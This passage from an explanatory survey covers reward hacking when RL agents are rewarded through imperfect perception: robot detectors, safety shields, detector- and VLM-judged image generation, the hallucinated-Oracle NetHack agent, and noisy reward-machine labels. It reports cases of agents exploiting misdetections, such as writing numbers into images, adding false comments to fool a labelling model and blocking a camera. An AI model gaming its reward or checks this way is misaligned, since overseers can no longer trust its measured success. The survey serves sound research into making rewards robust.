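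If the robot meets no situation more than C times as often as it appears in the test set, the robot's error rate is at most C times the test error. Here C is 30, but designers rarely know C in advance because training determines which situations the robot meets. No such limit exists for situations missing from the test set.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, call this problem closed-loop distribution shift. They studied a four-legged robot that had to cross rooms full of chairs. A pre-trained detector drew a box around each chair, and the researchers enlarged the boxes to allow for errors. They chose the amount by conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin that new errors will exceed only at a chosen rate. Their calibration data came from 400 simulated rooms with known chair positions.

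Averaging the errors over the robot's possible positions in each room gave a margin of 5 cm, while using the worst error from any of 2,000 positions gave a margin of 75 cm. Both margins were meant to limit misdetections, in which the robot's map showed part of a chair as free space, to 15% of trials.

The averaged version misdetected in 54% of trials, and the worst-case version in 0%. When the researchers changed only the planner, giving ten times as much weight to the remaining distance to the goal, these rates rose to 64% and 2%. So changing the robot's planning altered the error rate of an unchanged detector, and a margin based on average errors was far too small under either planner.

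Although misdetections increased after the change, collisions with the averaged margin fell from 14% to 2%, even though Dixit and colleagues describe the shift as leading to more collisions. Whether an error causes harm depends on where the robot is going. In tests of a physical robot across 30 chair arrangements in a real room, the worst-case margin kept 90% of trials safe, while the averaged margin led to collisions in half.

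This method handles missed objects better than Hunt and colleagues' assumption does. If the detector overlooks a chair during calibration, the margin has to grow until the other boxes cover it, so misses count as errors. But the guarantee holds only if new rooms resemble the calibration rooms, and it covers only stationary obstacles that someone has marked. The researchers would like to extend it to moving objects and their labels, such as "pedestrian" or "bicyclist", the distinction Uber's system got wrong.

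### Recent guarantees for imperfect perception

Newer methods use a shield, a program that blocks an action unless it appears safe enough given the detector's possible errors. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) has the detector return a set of possible states instead of a single guess, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. Conformal prediction ensures that the set contains the true state with a chosen probability, but only for data like the calibration data. A policy that visits different states may produce different data.

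In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) address this by estimating the detector's error rates separately for each state. A new policy changes how often the robot meets people at close range, but not how often the detector misses a person at that range. The error rates might also change after deployment, for example because of the weather, so they calculate an interval for each rate and block any action that could be too dangerous under some combination of rates within those intervals.

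Separate rates help only if the states distinguish whatever affects the detector. If the kitchen's list of states includes "person present" but not the person's distance, the miss rate for that one state is 1% in the test images and 30% beside the cooks. This omission lets the policy change a rate that was assumed to be fixed, possibly to a value outside its interval, which would undermine a guarantee about misdetections.

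The guarantee also weakens with time. In their test systems, if the shield allows only actions that are safe with probability at least β, an agent stays safe for H steps with probability at least β^H. This assumes that the true error rates lie within the intervals. With β = 0.95, the highest value they tested, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 36%. Scarbro and Mangal note that the actual probability can be much higher.

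Their experiments show that extra caution can reduce failures but leave the system stuck, with every action blocked. In a simulation of an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, the most cautious version of their shield failed in 25.5% of runs and got stuck in another 21.5%. A simpler shield that used single estimates instead of intervals failed in 35.5% and got stuck in 15.5%. In a grid with obstacles, where 50 states produced only three different observations, the cautious shield cut failures from 16% to 6% but got stuck in 80% of runs. A shield may have to block nearly every action when a description merges so many states.

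The aircraft simulation has 16 states, one for failure and 15 that combine the aircraft's distance from the centre line with its heading. It therefore represents a runway with a fuel truck on it and an empty runway as the same state, and no error rate in the model could reflect the difference.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) correct the detector's output while a car is driving. Their program learns from earlier data which true situations could have produced each output, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. They collected 45 simulated scenarios, in various weather and road conditions, in which a camera-based cruise control had violated its safety requirements. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them (73%) and made journeys 2.8% longer on average. The researchers link the remaining failures to cases where the learned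 set did not include the true situation.

This seems a good tradeoff for known sources of error such as rain and fog, but the method relies on experts to name the conditions that affect the camera. If they forget glare from a low sun, the program may learn sets that are too narrow for a bright evening, and the controller will treat a dangerous distance as a safe one.

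## Agents that exploit the perception module

An agent can gain from a detector's mistakes if its reward depends on the detector's output. Training then makes the mistakes that increase reward more common, however rare they were at first. Uber's test car, by contrast, gained nothing when its software misclassified a pedestrian.

### How training finds the mistakes

Suppose the kitchen robot's rack is polished steel, and a plate that leans at one particular angle casts a reflection that the detector counts as a second plate. In ordinary work this happens with one plate in 1,000, so a test on ordinary pictures would put the error rate at 0.1%. In 10,000 placements during training, the robot produces about ten such reflections. Each of these placements earns a reward of 2 instead of 1, and the learning algorithm raises the probability of actions that earn more than average. The robot may end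 up leaning every plate at that angle, even if it has no concept of a reflection. The detector's error rate would then be 100%, although the detector itself hasn't changed.

The search can also produce inputs unlike any the module's developers tested. Dharna and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming, a system that searched for prompts that made a language model respond unsafely, using a classifier to score the responses. The search found prompts so strange that the classifier labelled safe responses as unsafe, and these useless prompts filled the collection. The researchers fixed this by replacing the classifier's scores with a judge that compared responses, which was harder to exploit.

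An exploit can use an omission, a misdetection or both. Behaviour that would still earn its reward under a perfect perception module exploits an omission, because a perfect module would remove only the misdetections. Leaning the plates exploits a misdetection, since a perfect module would not count reflections. Fast, careless racking exploits an omission, since chipped plates would still count, and training only has to change the mix of states within a cell to produce it. A robot that leaned chipped plates at the angle that gets reflections counted would exploit both.

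### An image generator trained on a detector

In image generation, the agent outputs only a picture, so the effect of a detector reward is easy to inspect. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, a text-to-image model, on several rewards. One used Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in a text, to check whether the picture contained the objects in the prompt, in the right number and arrangement.

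Over about 3,000 training steps, the detector's score rose steadily, while scores for predicted human preference, aesthetic appeal and image quality clearly fell. The pictures became simpler and more centred on objects. They often had structural artefacts, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs or a human body merged with a bear's head. The same faults appeared under every reward tested, including one that combined the detector's score with the human-preference score.

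Hong and colleagues then collected 202 pairs of pictures in which people had judged one picture to be free of artefacts and the other to contain them. The detector reward gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, scored the clean picture higher in 46, and scored the flawed one higher in 13. A single tie is enough to refute sufficiency. Because the researchers chose the pairs to show artefacts, these counts don't indicate how often ties occur among pictures in general.

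These ties suggest that the reward leaves out artefacts, since even a perfect detector would count a bent racket as a racket. When the detector reward did score the two pictures differently, it favoured the clean one in 46 of 59 cases, so there is little sign that artefacts raised its scores. The merged bear and human is a less clear case, because nobody specified whether it should count as a bear, a person or both.

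A score can also miss artefacts without producing ties. The human-preference score never tied, but it was higher for the clean picture in only 108 of 202 pairs, barely better than chance.

### Did the detector reward make the pictures worse?

Other results from the same experiments are more favourable to the detector. On WISE, a benchmark where the language model GPT-4o scores images, the trained model scored higher than it had before training. The overall score is weighted 70% on consistency with the prompt, 20% on realism and 10% on aesthetic quality. The two Janus-Pro models in the table have about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

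| | Before training | Detector reward | Detector reward plus ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, overall | 0.278 | 0.329 | 0.382 |
| Smaller model, realism | 0.355 | 0.410 | 0.555 |
| Larger model, overall | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| Larger model, realism | 0.547 | 0.517 | 0.630 |

For the smaller model, GPT-4o's marks improved in every respect under the detector reward, even realism, so by that measure this was not reward hacking. The aesthetic score fell during training, but the aesthetic mark on WISE rose. These are different measures, and nobody has shown which is closer to what people want.

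The larger model's results fit the omission account better. Its consistency score rose from 0.434 to 0.445, while its realism and aesthetic scores fell. We would expect this pattern from a reward that covers only the objects in a picture. The overall score barely changed, from 0.4685 to 0.4689, because the gain and the losses nearly cancelled.

The smaller model's gain is also weak evidence that the detector itself helped. In *IRIS*, Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with no detector or other outside judge. They rewarded it for being less certain of its own output, because they had noticed that high certainty went with plain, uniform pictures. This raised the WISE score to 0.376, above the 0.329 reached with the detector. The training prompts and number of steps differed, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that a small model can gain on WISE from many kinds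 of further training.

Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward as a repair. They ask a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and use the probability of "no" as an extra reward. An automatic procedure tuned the wording of the question on roughly 200 labelled pictures. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, and adding it to the detector reward improved both models' overall and realism marks. But ArtifactReward is also a perception module. It scored the flawed picture higher in 39 pairs, and longer training might produce more flawed pictures that it scores highly.

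Researchers sometimes describe object-based rewards as more trustworthy than learned judgments of quality. In *BLIP3o-NEXT*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2025) call the GenEval benchmark, which scores a picture on its objects and their number, colours and positions, a "verifiable" reward. After training on this reward, their 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.91 on GenEval, ahead of a 27-billion-parameter model at 0.87. The pictures they show do have better object composition. But the reward and the headline evaluation use the same measure, so the 0.91 doesn't show whether training damaged anything GenEval leaves out. The paper names metric design as the central challenge in this kind of training.

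A reward can also fail when the detector's boxes contain everything that matters. *VLM-R1* (2025) trained a vision-language model to detect objects and rewarded it by average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy. The prompts named every category in the picture and several that were absent. The model learned to list every named category, often with duplicate boxes, and still got a fairly high reward. The failure came from the reward formula, which took in the surplus boxes but penalised them too little, rather than from an omission or a misdetection. Adding a term that discouraged overlong lists corrected the problem.

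### Writing the answer into the picture

A caption can describe far more than a list of boxes, but it gives a generator other ways to earn reward. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator with a reward based on captions. LLaVA, a vision-language model, captioned each picture, and a program called BERTScore measured how much of the prompt's meaning the caption covered.

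When prompts specified a number of animals, the generator learned to write something like that number into the picture instead of drawing that many. One picture had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA apparently took the number from the writing.

This is mainly a misdetection, because a caption can state the number of turtles and this one stated it wrongly. But an omission may also have contributed, since the reward measured how much of the prompt appeared in the caption, and anything extra in the picture therefore lowered it little. Even an accurate caption, such as "eight turtles under a misspelled label reading six turtles", contains the requested words and might earn much of the reward. A more accurate captioner might therefore reduce the exploit without ending it.

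Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case with computer code. A language model wrote programming puzzles, and a second model labelled the skills each puzzle required, so that the system could build a varied collection. The first model began to add comments at the top of simple, irrelevant programs, claiming that the programs required advanced skills, and the second model copied those claims into its labels. The researchers removed the comments before labelling, which worked because the comments weren't needed to judge the code. The writing is harder to separate out in Black and colleagues' case, because their generator put it in the picture being judged.

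### The hallucinated Oracle

The perception module doesn't have to be a neural network. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a game set in a dungeon with many levels. In one task, the agent gets a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. A program counts the task as complete when a character next to the agent appears to be the Oracle.

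Reaching the Oracle takes so many steps that agents almost never earn this reward by chance, so Klissarov and colleagues added a second reward. They had the language model Llama 2 compare pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens", and trained a network to reward the kinds of message Llama 2 preferred. With both rewards, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

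When the researchers looked at how the agent played, they found that it almost never left the first level. It did the following:

1. It survived, often for thousands of steps, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made it hallucinate.
3. It found another monster and did not attack it, even if the monster attacked first.
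4. While hallucinating, the agent sees monsters in changing forms. It waited until the one beside it looked like the Oracle.

If the description is supposed to record whether the Oracle is next to the agent, this is a misdetection, and the agent causes it, as the gardening agent did by stepping into the bucket. If the check was only meant to record the displayed symbol, it worked as intended, and the designers left out whether the agent was hallucinating. The first reading fits the stated task better, but under either one the remedy is for the program to check whether the agent is hallucinating, which the game shows on the screen. Klissarov and colleagues report that their method still performed well, though with a lower success rate, on a modified task that counts success only when the agent is not hallucinating.

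The agent learned the trick only when trained on both rewards. An agent trained only on the task reward did not find it, and the language model's preferences generally led to sensible play. But those preferences taught the agent to fight and survive, which let it reach the loophole in the task reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition".

The outcome also depended on the prompt's wording. When the researchers rephrased the prompt for Llama 2 but kept nearly the same meaning, the resulting agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. The program that checked for success was just as easy to fool as before. So one training run without an exploit doesn't show that the reward is sound, because an agent trained slightly differently may find one.

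*AI Finds A Way*, the 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues, retells the case and describes the reward function as "blind to the hallucination". It gives the success rate as 40%, but the original paper reports about 30%. It notes that earlier algorithms tested in this environment had not found the exploit, and that the researchers suspected their language-model reward had made the search more powerful. If so, years without a known exploit are weak evidence that a reward will be safe for a more capable agent.

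The same collection describes an agent in the video game Minecraft that earned rewards for obtaining items such as a crafting table. By clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment, it could make an item appear in the inventory without crafting it. The reward program counted the phantom item, but the agent couldn't use it to make anything else, so training stalled at the first tools. A version of the agent that had first learned from recordings of people playing the first minutes of the game avoided this problem. It already knew how to make real tools, and larger rewards later depended on having them, which made the misdetection less attractive to exploit.

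### Vision-language models as judges of robots

Many robotics researchers now use a vision-language model as the reward. They show it a video of the robot and a written instruction, and ask whether the robot succeeded or how far it got. Unlike a similarity score, a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, so a wrong answer can be called a misdetection.

Early results were encouraging. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) trained agents only on a reward from a vision-language model and recorded the true reward without showing it to them. The two rewards rose together with a steady gap between them, and within the training budget the true reward never dropped while the model's reward kept climbing. More accurate vision-language models can also produce better agents, which the paper tested with models of several sizes.

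Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg, with a version of Qwen3-VL as the judge that supplied the reward. In five training runs, the reward from the judge rose to a high level, but the robot never completed the task. The judge often reported success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut.

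The results may differ because success is easier to see in some tasks than in others. One of the 2023 tasks was to open an app on an Android phone, which changes the whole screen, whereas a nut just above its peg looks much like a nut on it. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies also used different models and amounts of training.

Newer and larger models make the same kind of mistake. *RoboReward* (2026) examined Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained on robotics data. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a robot dropped a product into the wrong basket. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both counted this as progress, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave it full credit.

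Specialised models were not reliably better. On the basket video, VLAC-Cut was the only evaluator shown that ended near the correct score of zero. But on another video, in which a robot failed three times before two flowers stayed in a vase, VLAC-Cut's score rose through every failure. Claude Opus 5.5 made the opposite error on that video, ending near zero although the robot had done half the task. These are individual recordings, and no agent trained on the scores. They show that current models make errors that an agent could exploit, but not how easily an agent would find them.

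### Why false positives do more harm

A judge can err by rewarding a failure (a false positive) or by withholding reward from a success (a false negative). *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) compared the two by flipping correct rewards at random. False positives hurt learning much more than false negatives.

Some arithmetic makes this plausible. Let p be the robot's chance of success, t the chance that the judge recognises a success, and f the chance that it rewards a failure. The share of rewards that go to failures is

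f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + tp].

A respectable judge might reward 90% of successes (t = 90%) and 5% of failures (f = 5%). If the robot succeeds half the time, about 5% of its rewards are false. The judge is least useful at the start of training, when the robot most needs guidance. The robot might succeed only 1% of the time then, and about 85% of its rewards would be false.

Random errors of this kind slow learning but don't change the goal. The expected reward is f + (t − f)p, which still increases with p as long as t is greater than f. The goal changes when some failures fool the judge more often than others. Suppose the robot can always reach a position that the judge mistakes for success 60% of the time, which earns it 0.6 per attempt on average. A real attempt at the task earns 0.05 + 0.85p, so the robot would have to succeed in about 65% of real attempts before they earned more. A robot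 that succeeds 1% of the time earns only about 0.06 per real attempt, so it gets far more reward from going to the misjudged position than from practising the task.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) tested simulated judges in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are rare. All the agents in the main comparison earned a bonus for exploring new situations. Agents with only this bonus, which in effect had a judge that never gave any reward, learned faster than agents that also had a judge that sometimes rewarded failures (false positives).

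Designers can often improve a judge by making it stricter. *VLAW* (2026) found that a model which simply answered yes or no was too optimistic, so it counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts. The threshold is easy to add, but it doesn't help when the judge is confident that a failed attempt succeeded, and a trained agent is likely to find these cases.

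Gumbsch and colleagues improve the instruction given to the judge. They start with between 3 and 10 successful demonstrations and cut each one off at every possible point, which gives many clips of unfinished attempts and a few of finished ones. A second vision-language model sees examples the judge got wrong and proposes a new instruction. The system keeps it if it raises

(share of failures correctly rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes correctly accepted).

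The small weight makes avoiding false positives the priority, but it also means that an instruction that leads the judge to reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The search rarely recovered from such an instruction, so the method runs it several times and keeps the best result. The tuned instructions led to better policies than other vision-language rewards across the simulated tasks, and a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot.

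This is good evidence that tuning that takes few resources can remove common mistakes, such as accepting a nut that the arm has only lifted. But every failure in the tuning data is an unfinished part of a competent demonstration. The data contain none of the odd positions an agent might discover for itself, so the method does not directly protect against them.

### Camera angles

A camera picture is already an abstraction of the scene before any model judges it. Suppose the kitchen robot should touch a plate two metres from the camera, but its gripper stops 10 cm short, directly between the plate and the camera. In the picture, the gripper is in the right place but looks about 5% larger than it should. A judge that can't detect this difference gives the same reward whether or not the robot closes the gap, which is how the robot claw came to hover in front of its object.

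Such an exploit can involve both kinds of failure. The judge's answer, "touching", is a misdetection. But if the picture doesn't contain enough depth information to distinguish the two positions, a better judge of the same picture couldn't correct the error.

*MARVL* (2026) lists sensitivity to the camera's perspective among the main weaknesses of vision-language rewards. In *RMTL* (2026), a vision-language model gave substantially different scores to pictures of a robot taken at the same instant by six cameras. An agent trained on one camera's score could therefore gain reward by moving to wherever that score is too high.

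As a remedy, *RMTL* averages the six scores, which gives a smoother reward over time than any single camera. Averaging reduces the gain from an exploit but doesn't eliminate it. If a failed attempt scores 0.2 on all six cameras and the robot finds a position that scores 1 on one of them, the average rises from 0.2 to 0.33. Using the lowest score instead would remove this gain.

But using the lowest score also causes a problem when a camera can't see the important event. In another video from *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed it. The front camera showed every step, but the wrist camera faced the front of the drawer and didn't show the placement. Most evaluators reasonably withheld credit when they had only the wrist view, so a reward based on the lowest score would have denied the robot credit for a real success.

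Adding cameras also doesn't help if the agent can block them. In the Camera Dropbox gridworld from *MONA*, a camera ends the episode once it detects a box entering the hole. The grid has two boxes, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, the episode continues and the agent can collect the reward more than once. The reward for each box is accurate, but the misdetection affects when the episode ends.

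### Rewards that hardly depend on the picture

Vision-language models can themselves be the agents. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained versions of Qwen3-VL to answer questions about pictures. In the main task, the model should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The researchers compared three rewards:

- The first scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals.
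- The second also looked for keywords from a reference answer.
- The third added a check for visual evidence, which looked for words naming things in the picture, and penalties for invented details.

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that this model classified as reward hacking, by the size of the trained model in billions of parameters.

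| Reward | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| With reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| With visual evidence as well | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

The first reward is an extreme case of omission, since a refusal earns the same reward for two pictures that call for opposite responses. During training, the smallest model's reward rose while the judged quality of its answers fell by about 1 point on a 10-point scale. Larger models did better, but at 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of the answers were still worse than before this training.

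Yao and colleagues also checked whether training had caused these failures or left old ones in place, by looking only at answers that earned more reward than the original model's answers. In several settings, including the form-only reward at the smallest and largest sizes, hacking was more common among these than among answers in general, so the increases in reward went disproportionately to bad answers.

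The result was milder on a second task, answering questions about charts. When only format was rewarded, the reward grew 4.7-fold and accuracy only 1.1-fold. This is partly a case of wasted training, since accuracy still rose slightly, but the judge's overall rating of the answers fell.

The third reward filled a gap in the description by adding visual evidence, but hacking increased at every size compared with the second reward. The program that computed the new entry was unreliable. A model could exploit its misdetections and satisfy the check by mentioning plausible objects, whether or not they were in the picture or relevant to the answer.

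Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only when the check is reliable. They base this partly on the chart task, where a vision-language model rather than a keyword program checked the evidence, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The conclusion is plausible, but this comparison is weak support for it because the drop is small and the task changed along with the checker. The model that checked the evidence during training also judged the results, so an agent that had learned to satisfy it would look good in the evaluation too.

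## Reward machines with unreliable propositions

A reward machine's rules are exact, but they depend on a labelling function to determine which propositions are true. In a real building, this function would usually be a set of sensors or neural networks, which make mistakes.

### One delivery, step by step

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine over a set of propositions P. It consists of:

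- a finite set U of machine states, one of which, u₀, is the starting state
- a set F of terminal states, which end the episode
- a transition function δᵤ, which takes the current machine state and the set of propositions now true, and gives the next machine state
- a reward function δᵣ, which takes the same two inputs and gives a number

Their machine for delivering coffee without breaking any decorations needs two states, u₀ (no coffee yet) and u₁ (carrying coffee), plus an end state. A short successful delivery runs like this:

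| Step | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Stays in u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | Coffee | u₀ to u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | Nothing | Stays in u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | Office | u₁ to end | 1 |

If the label at step 3 had been "decoration", the episode would have ended there with no reward. The agent's position and the machine state together determine the reward. Position alone isn't enough, because reaching the office gives a reward only in u₁, so the agent usually gets the machine state as an extra input.

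The reward at each step is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)), where L is the labelling function and the agent has moved from s to s′ by action a. The machine therefore applies its rules only to the labels L produces. If L returns "coffee" when the agent passes a tea urn, the machine moves to u₁ exactly as specified. A proof that the machine never rewards a delivery without coffee is only about the label "coffee", much as a safety monitor's proof is about detected positions.

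Toro Icarte and colleagues also define a more general reward machine, in which each machine state supplies a reward function over full environment states. This removes the restriction to labels, but someone would then have to write those functions, and the propositions were supposed to make that easier.

Most research does not address where labels come from. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* that nearly all deep learning work with such formal task descriptions uses handwritten labelling functions that read object locations directly from a simulator.

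### A wrong label at the wrong moment

*Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari and Cerutti, 2023) tests how much agents depend on perfect labels by training them without noise and then corrupting the labels. It uses two small worlds, each with three rooms and a hallway. In CookieWorld, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent has to find and eat it. In SymbolWorld, a sign in the first room tells the agent which symbol to collect and sometimes in which room. The right symbol earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one earns −1.

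All the agents had a correct, hand-written reward machine. At each step, with a probability called the noise level, the researchers removed one proposition from the label or swapped it for a random one.

| Noise level | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 84.24% | 99.30% |
| 30% | 61.35% | 96.58% |
| 50% | 45.18% | 92.87% |

Performance looks far more robust to noise in SymbolWorld than in CookieWorld, but the failures are more worrying. Agents that failed in CookieWorld ran out of time after 500 steps, while those that failed in SymbolWorld always collected a wrong symbol. At 30% noise, they took about 21 steps to do it, the same as successful agents took to reach the right one. The label for the sign determines which of several branches the reward machine follows, each for a different goal. If noise corrupts that label when it first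 appears, the agent pursues the wrong goal for the rest of the episode, even if every later label is correct.

Random noise seldom hits that moment, which partly explains the high success rate. An attacker who could choose when to corrupt a label would do much more damage. On the other hand, these agents were trained without noise and had no chance to learn caution, so the results don't show how well an agent could cope if it expected errors.

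### Three ways to handle a doubtful label

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, study agents that expect errors in the labels. The agent can't see the true labels, so it has to work out which state the reward machine is in using estimates from a model, such as a trained network.

The running example is a mining robot that should dig up gold and deliver it to a depot. The reward machine gives a reward of 1 when the robot digs up gold and then reaches the depot. Four cells in the grid contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, a worthless mineral that the robot can't reliably tell from gold. The robot has a fixed estimate of the probability that each cell contains gold. This estimate is 0.6 for one pyrite cell and 0.3 for the other.

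The naive method rounds each estimate to true or false. It rounds 0.6 to true, so a robot that digs in the first pyrite cell treats the gold as collected. The error persists because the method computes each machine state from the one before.

Independent updating keeps a probability instead. Let b be the robot's belief that it already has gold, and let p be the estimate for the cell where it digs. The new belief is

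b + (1 − b)p.

This looks like an improvement, but suppose the robot digs repeatedly in the cell with the 0.3 estimate. Its belief is 0.3 after one dig and 0.51 after two. After k digs it is

1 − 0.7ᵏ,

which passes 0.97 at the tenth dig. The correct belief is 0.3 throughout. Either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does, so the second dig adds no information. The formula would be right for ten different cells whose contents were unrelated.

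The third method, temporal dependency modelling, predicts the machine's state from the whole history, without first labelling each step. For the mining robot, Li and colleagues use a simple rule that changes the belief only on the first dig in each cell. In larger environments, they train a recurrent neural network on histories paired with the true machine state. Such a network carries information forward from earlier steps, so it can learn that a second dig in the same cell changes nothing.

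They also prove that a better estimator can't always fix the first two methods. Suppose a proposition is either true or false for a whole episode, with equal probability, and the machine moves permanently from u₀ to u₁ if it is true. Before any evidence arrives, the belief in u₁ should be 50%, which the naive method can't represent. If the agent then sees proof that the proposition is false, the belief should drop to zero. Independent updating can't lower it, because the machine has no transition from u₁ back to u₀. The third method gives the right belief in both cases if its predictor is good enough.

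### Red lights and dirty kitchens

Li and colleagues compared the methods in the mining task and three larger environments:

- In Traffic Light, the agent drives through a junction to fetch a package and then drives home. It earns 1 for each stage, and if it ran a red light it gets a penalty on arriving home. Its camera faces forwards only.
- In Kitchen, the agent starts outside a kitchen and should leave the house only when three chores are done. Each chore has a one in three chance of being done already, but the agent can't tell until it goes in.
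- In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car reads the name of a colour, touches the pillar of that colour and enters a portal.

In these three, the estimators were networks trained on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with true labels. The two baselines were an "oracle" agent that received the true labels and a memory-only agent that had a recurrent network but no reward machine to structure the task.

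The third method learned about as quickly as the oracle and reached similar performance in all four environments, while the memory-only agent made little progress in any. The other two methods did well in some environments and badly in others. This is how the agents behaved in three of them:

| | Naive | Independent updating | Direct prediction of machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Digs in the nearby pyrite cell and goes to the depot | Digs again and again in the same places | Digs in several different cells |
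| Traffic Light | Often reverses through the junction, even on red | Faces the light and waits for green | Faces the light and waits for green |
| Kitchen | Goes in and does the chores | Wanders about outside | Goes in and does the chores |

Reversing through the junction is quicker than waiting, and an agent in reverse can't see the light. The light is red less than half the time, so the naive method never counts a reversing agent as having run a red light. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, an earlier version of the work, that this gives the agent an incentive to drive backwards.

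The kitchen failure has the same cause as the repeated digging. At each step outside the kitchen, the estimator correctly gives each chore a one in three chance of being done. Independent updating treats every step as a separate chance, so after t steps it puts the probability that a given chore is done at 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps this is about 98%, and the agent has no reason to go in.

The naive agent succeeded here through a lucky error. The chance that a chore was done was one in three, which is less than a half, so the agent assumed that none of them was done. This was often wrong, but it led the agent to go into the kitchen and look. Good behaviour in one task is therefore weak evidence that an agent's beliefs about its progress are accurate.

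Colour Matching gave a similar result for a better reason. All three methods produced effective agents, although only the third was accurate when Li and colleagues tested it on random behaviour. The estimators were least certain when the car was barely close enough to a pillar to count as touching it, and a trained agent could drive closer to avoid this uncertainty. A policy can therefore lower its detector's error rate as well as raise it.

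The third method's network predicts the states of one machine, so a new task needs new training data with true machine states. If a transition is rare, there may never be enough examples of it. The other two methods can use a general-purpose model instead. When Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the colour of a cell in pictures of the traffic task, its outputs were nearly as useful as those of the specially trained network. But a better estimator would not have made the traffic light visible to the reversing agent.

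### The training reward was correct

In all these experiments, the agents' training reward came from the reward machine running on the true labels. A robot that delivered pyrite earned nothing for it, and an agent that reversed through a red light got the penalty. The agents lost reward because they misjudged their own progress, so these failures are not, strictly speaking, reward hacking, although they resemble it.

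Li and colleagues prove that changing the estimator never changes which behaviour is optimal, because the reward doesn't depend on the estimator. A bad estimator only makes the best behaviour harder to learn. In Traffic Light, for instance, the penalty arrives long after the agent has passed the junction, so the agent probably has trouble connecting it with reversing.

### If noisy labels also paid the reward

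A robot at work in a real kitchen or mine has no true labels to train on. Suppose its reward came from the same estimates that it uses to track its progress. The behaviours in the table would then be profitable:

- Under the naive method, delivering pyrite from the 0.6 cell would earn the full reward of 1. The agent pays 0.02 for each move in this task, so the nearest convincing pyrite would be better than real gold further away.
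- Under independent updating, ten digs in the 0.3 cell would earn about 0.97 at the depot. Digging costs nothing, so the robot could push this as close to 1 as it liked.
- The naive driver would never get a penalty for reversing on red.

In Kitchen, an agent would even get more reward by neglecting the chores than by doing them. Opening the door carries a penalty of 0.05, as does each chore, so an agent that does the chores gets at most about 0.85 on average, ignoring discounting. An agent that spent ten steps outside and then left would get about 0.95, because independent updating would by then assign that probability to all three chores being done, even though the true probability is 1 in 27.

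All of these would be reward hacking through misdetection, and more training would make them more common. Correct beliefs would prevent it. If an agent's final reward is the correct probability that it has succeeded, given everything in its history, its average reward equals its true success rate, so no policy can gain by exploiting the estimate. But a learned predictor is reliable only on histories like those in its training data. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, Li and colleagues kept training their networks on the agent's own behaviour, which helps but requires a continuing supply of true labels.

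*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* computes rewards from learned labels. The system first trains a classifier on recorded behaviour with true labels, then runs the reward machine on the classifier's output, so the agent never receives a true reward. When evaluated with the true labels, agents had learned navigation tasks in a gridworld and manipulation tasks with a simulated robot, including behaviours absent from the recordings. They also did better than agents whose rewards came from a single model of the whole task. So imperfect labels can be good enough to train on. However, a stronger agent, or one trained for longer, would be more likely to find and exploit the classifier's errors, and success in two simulated environments is limited evidence about that risk.

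### Learning the machine from noisy labels

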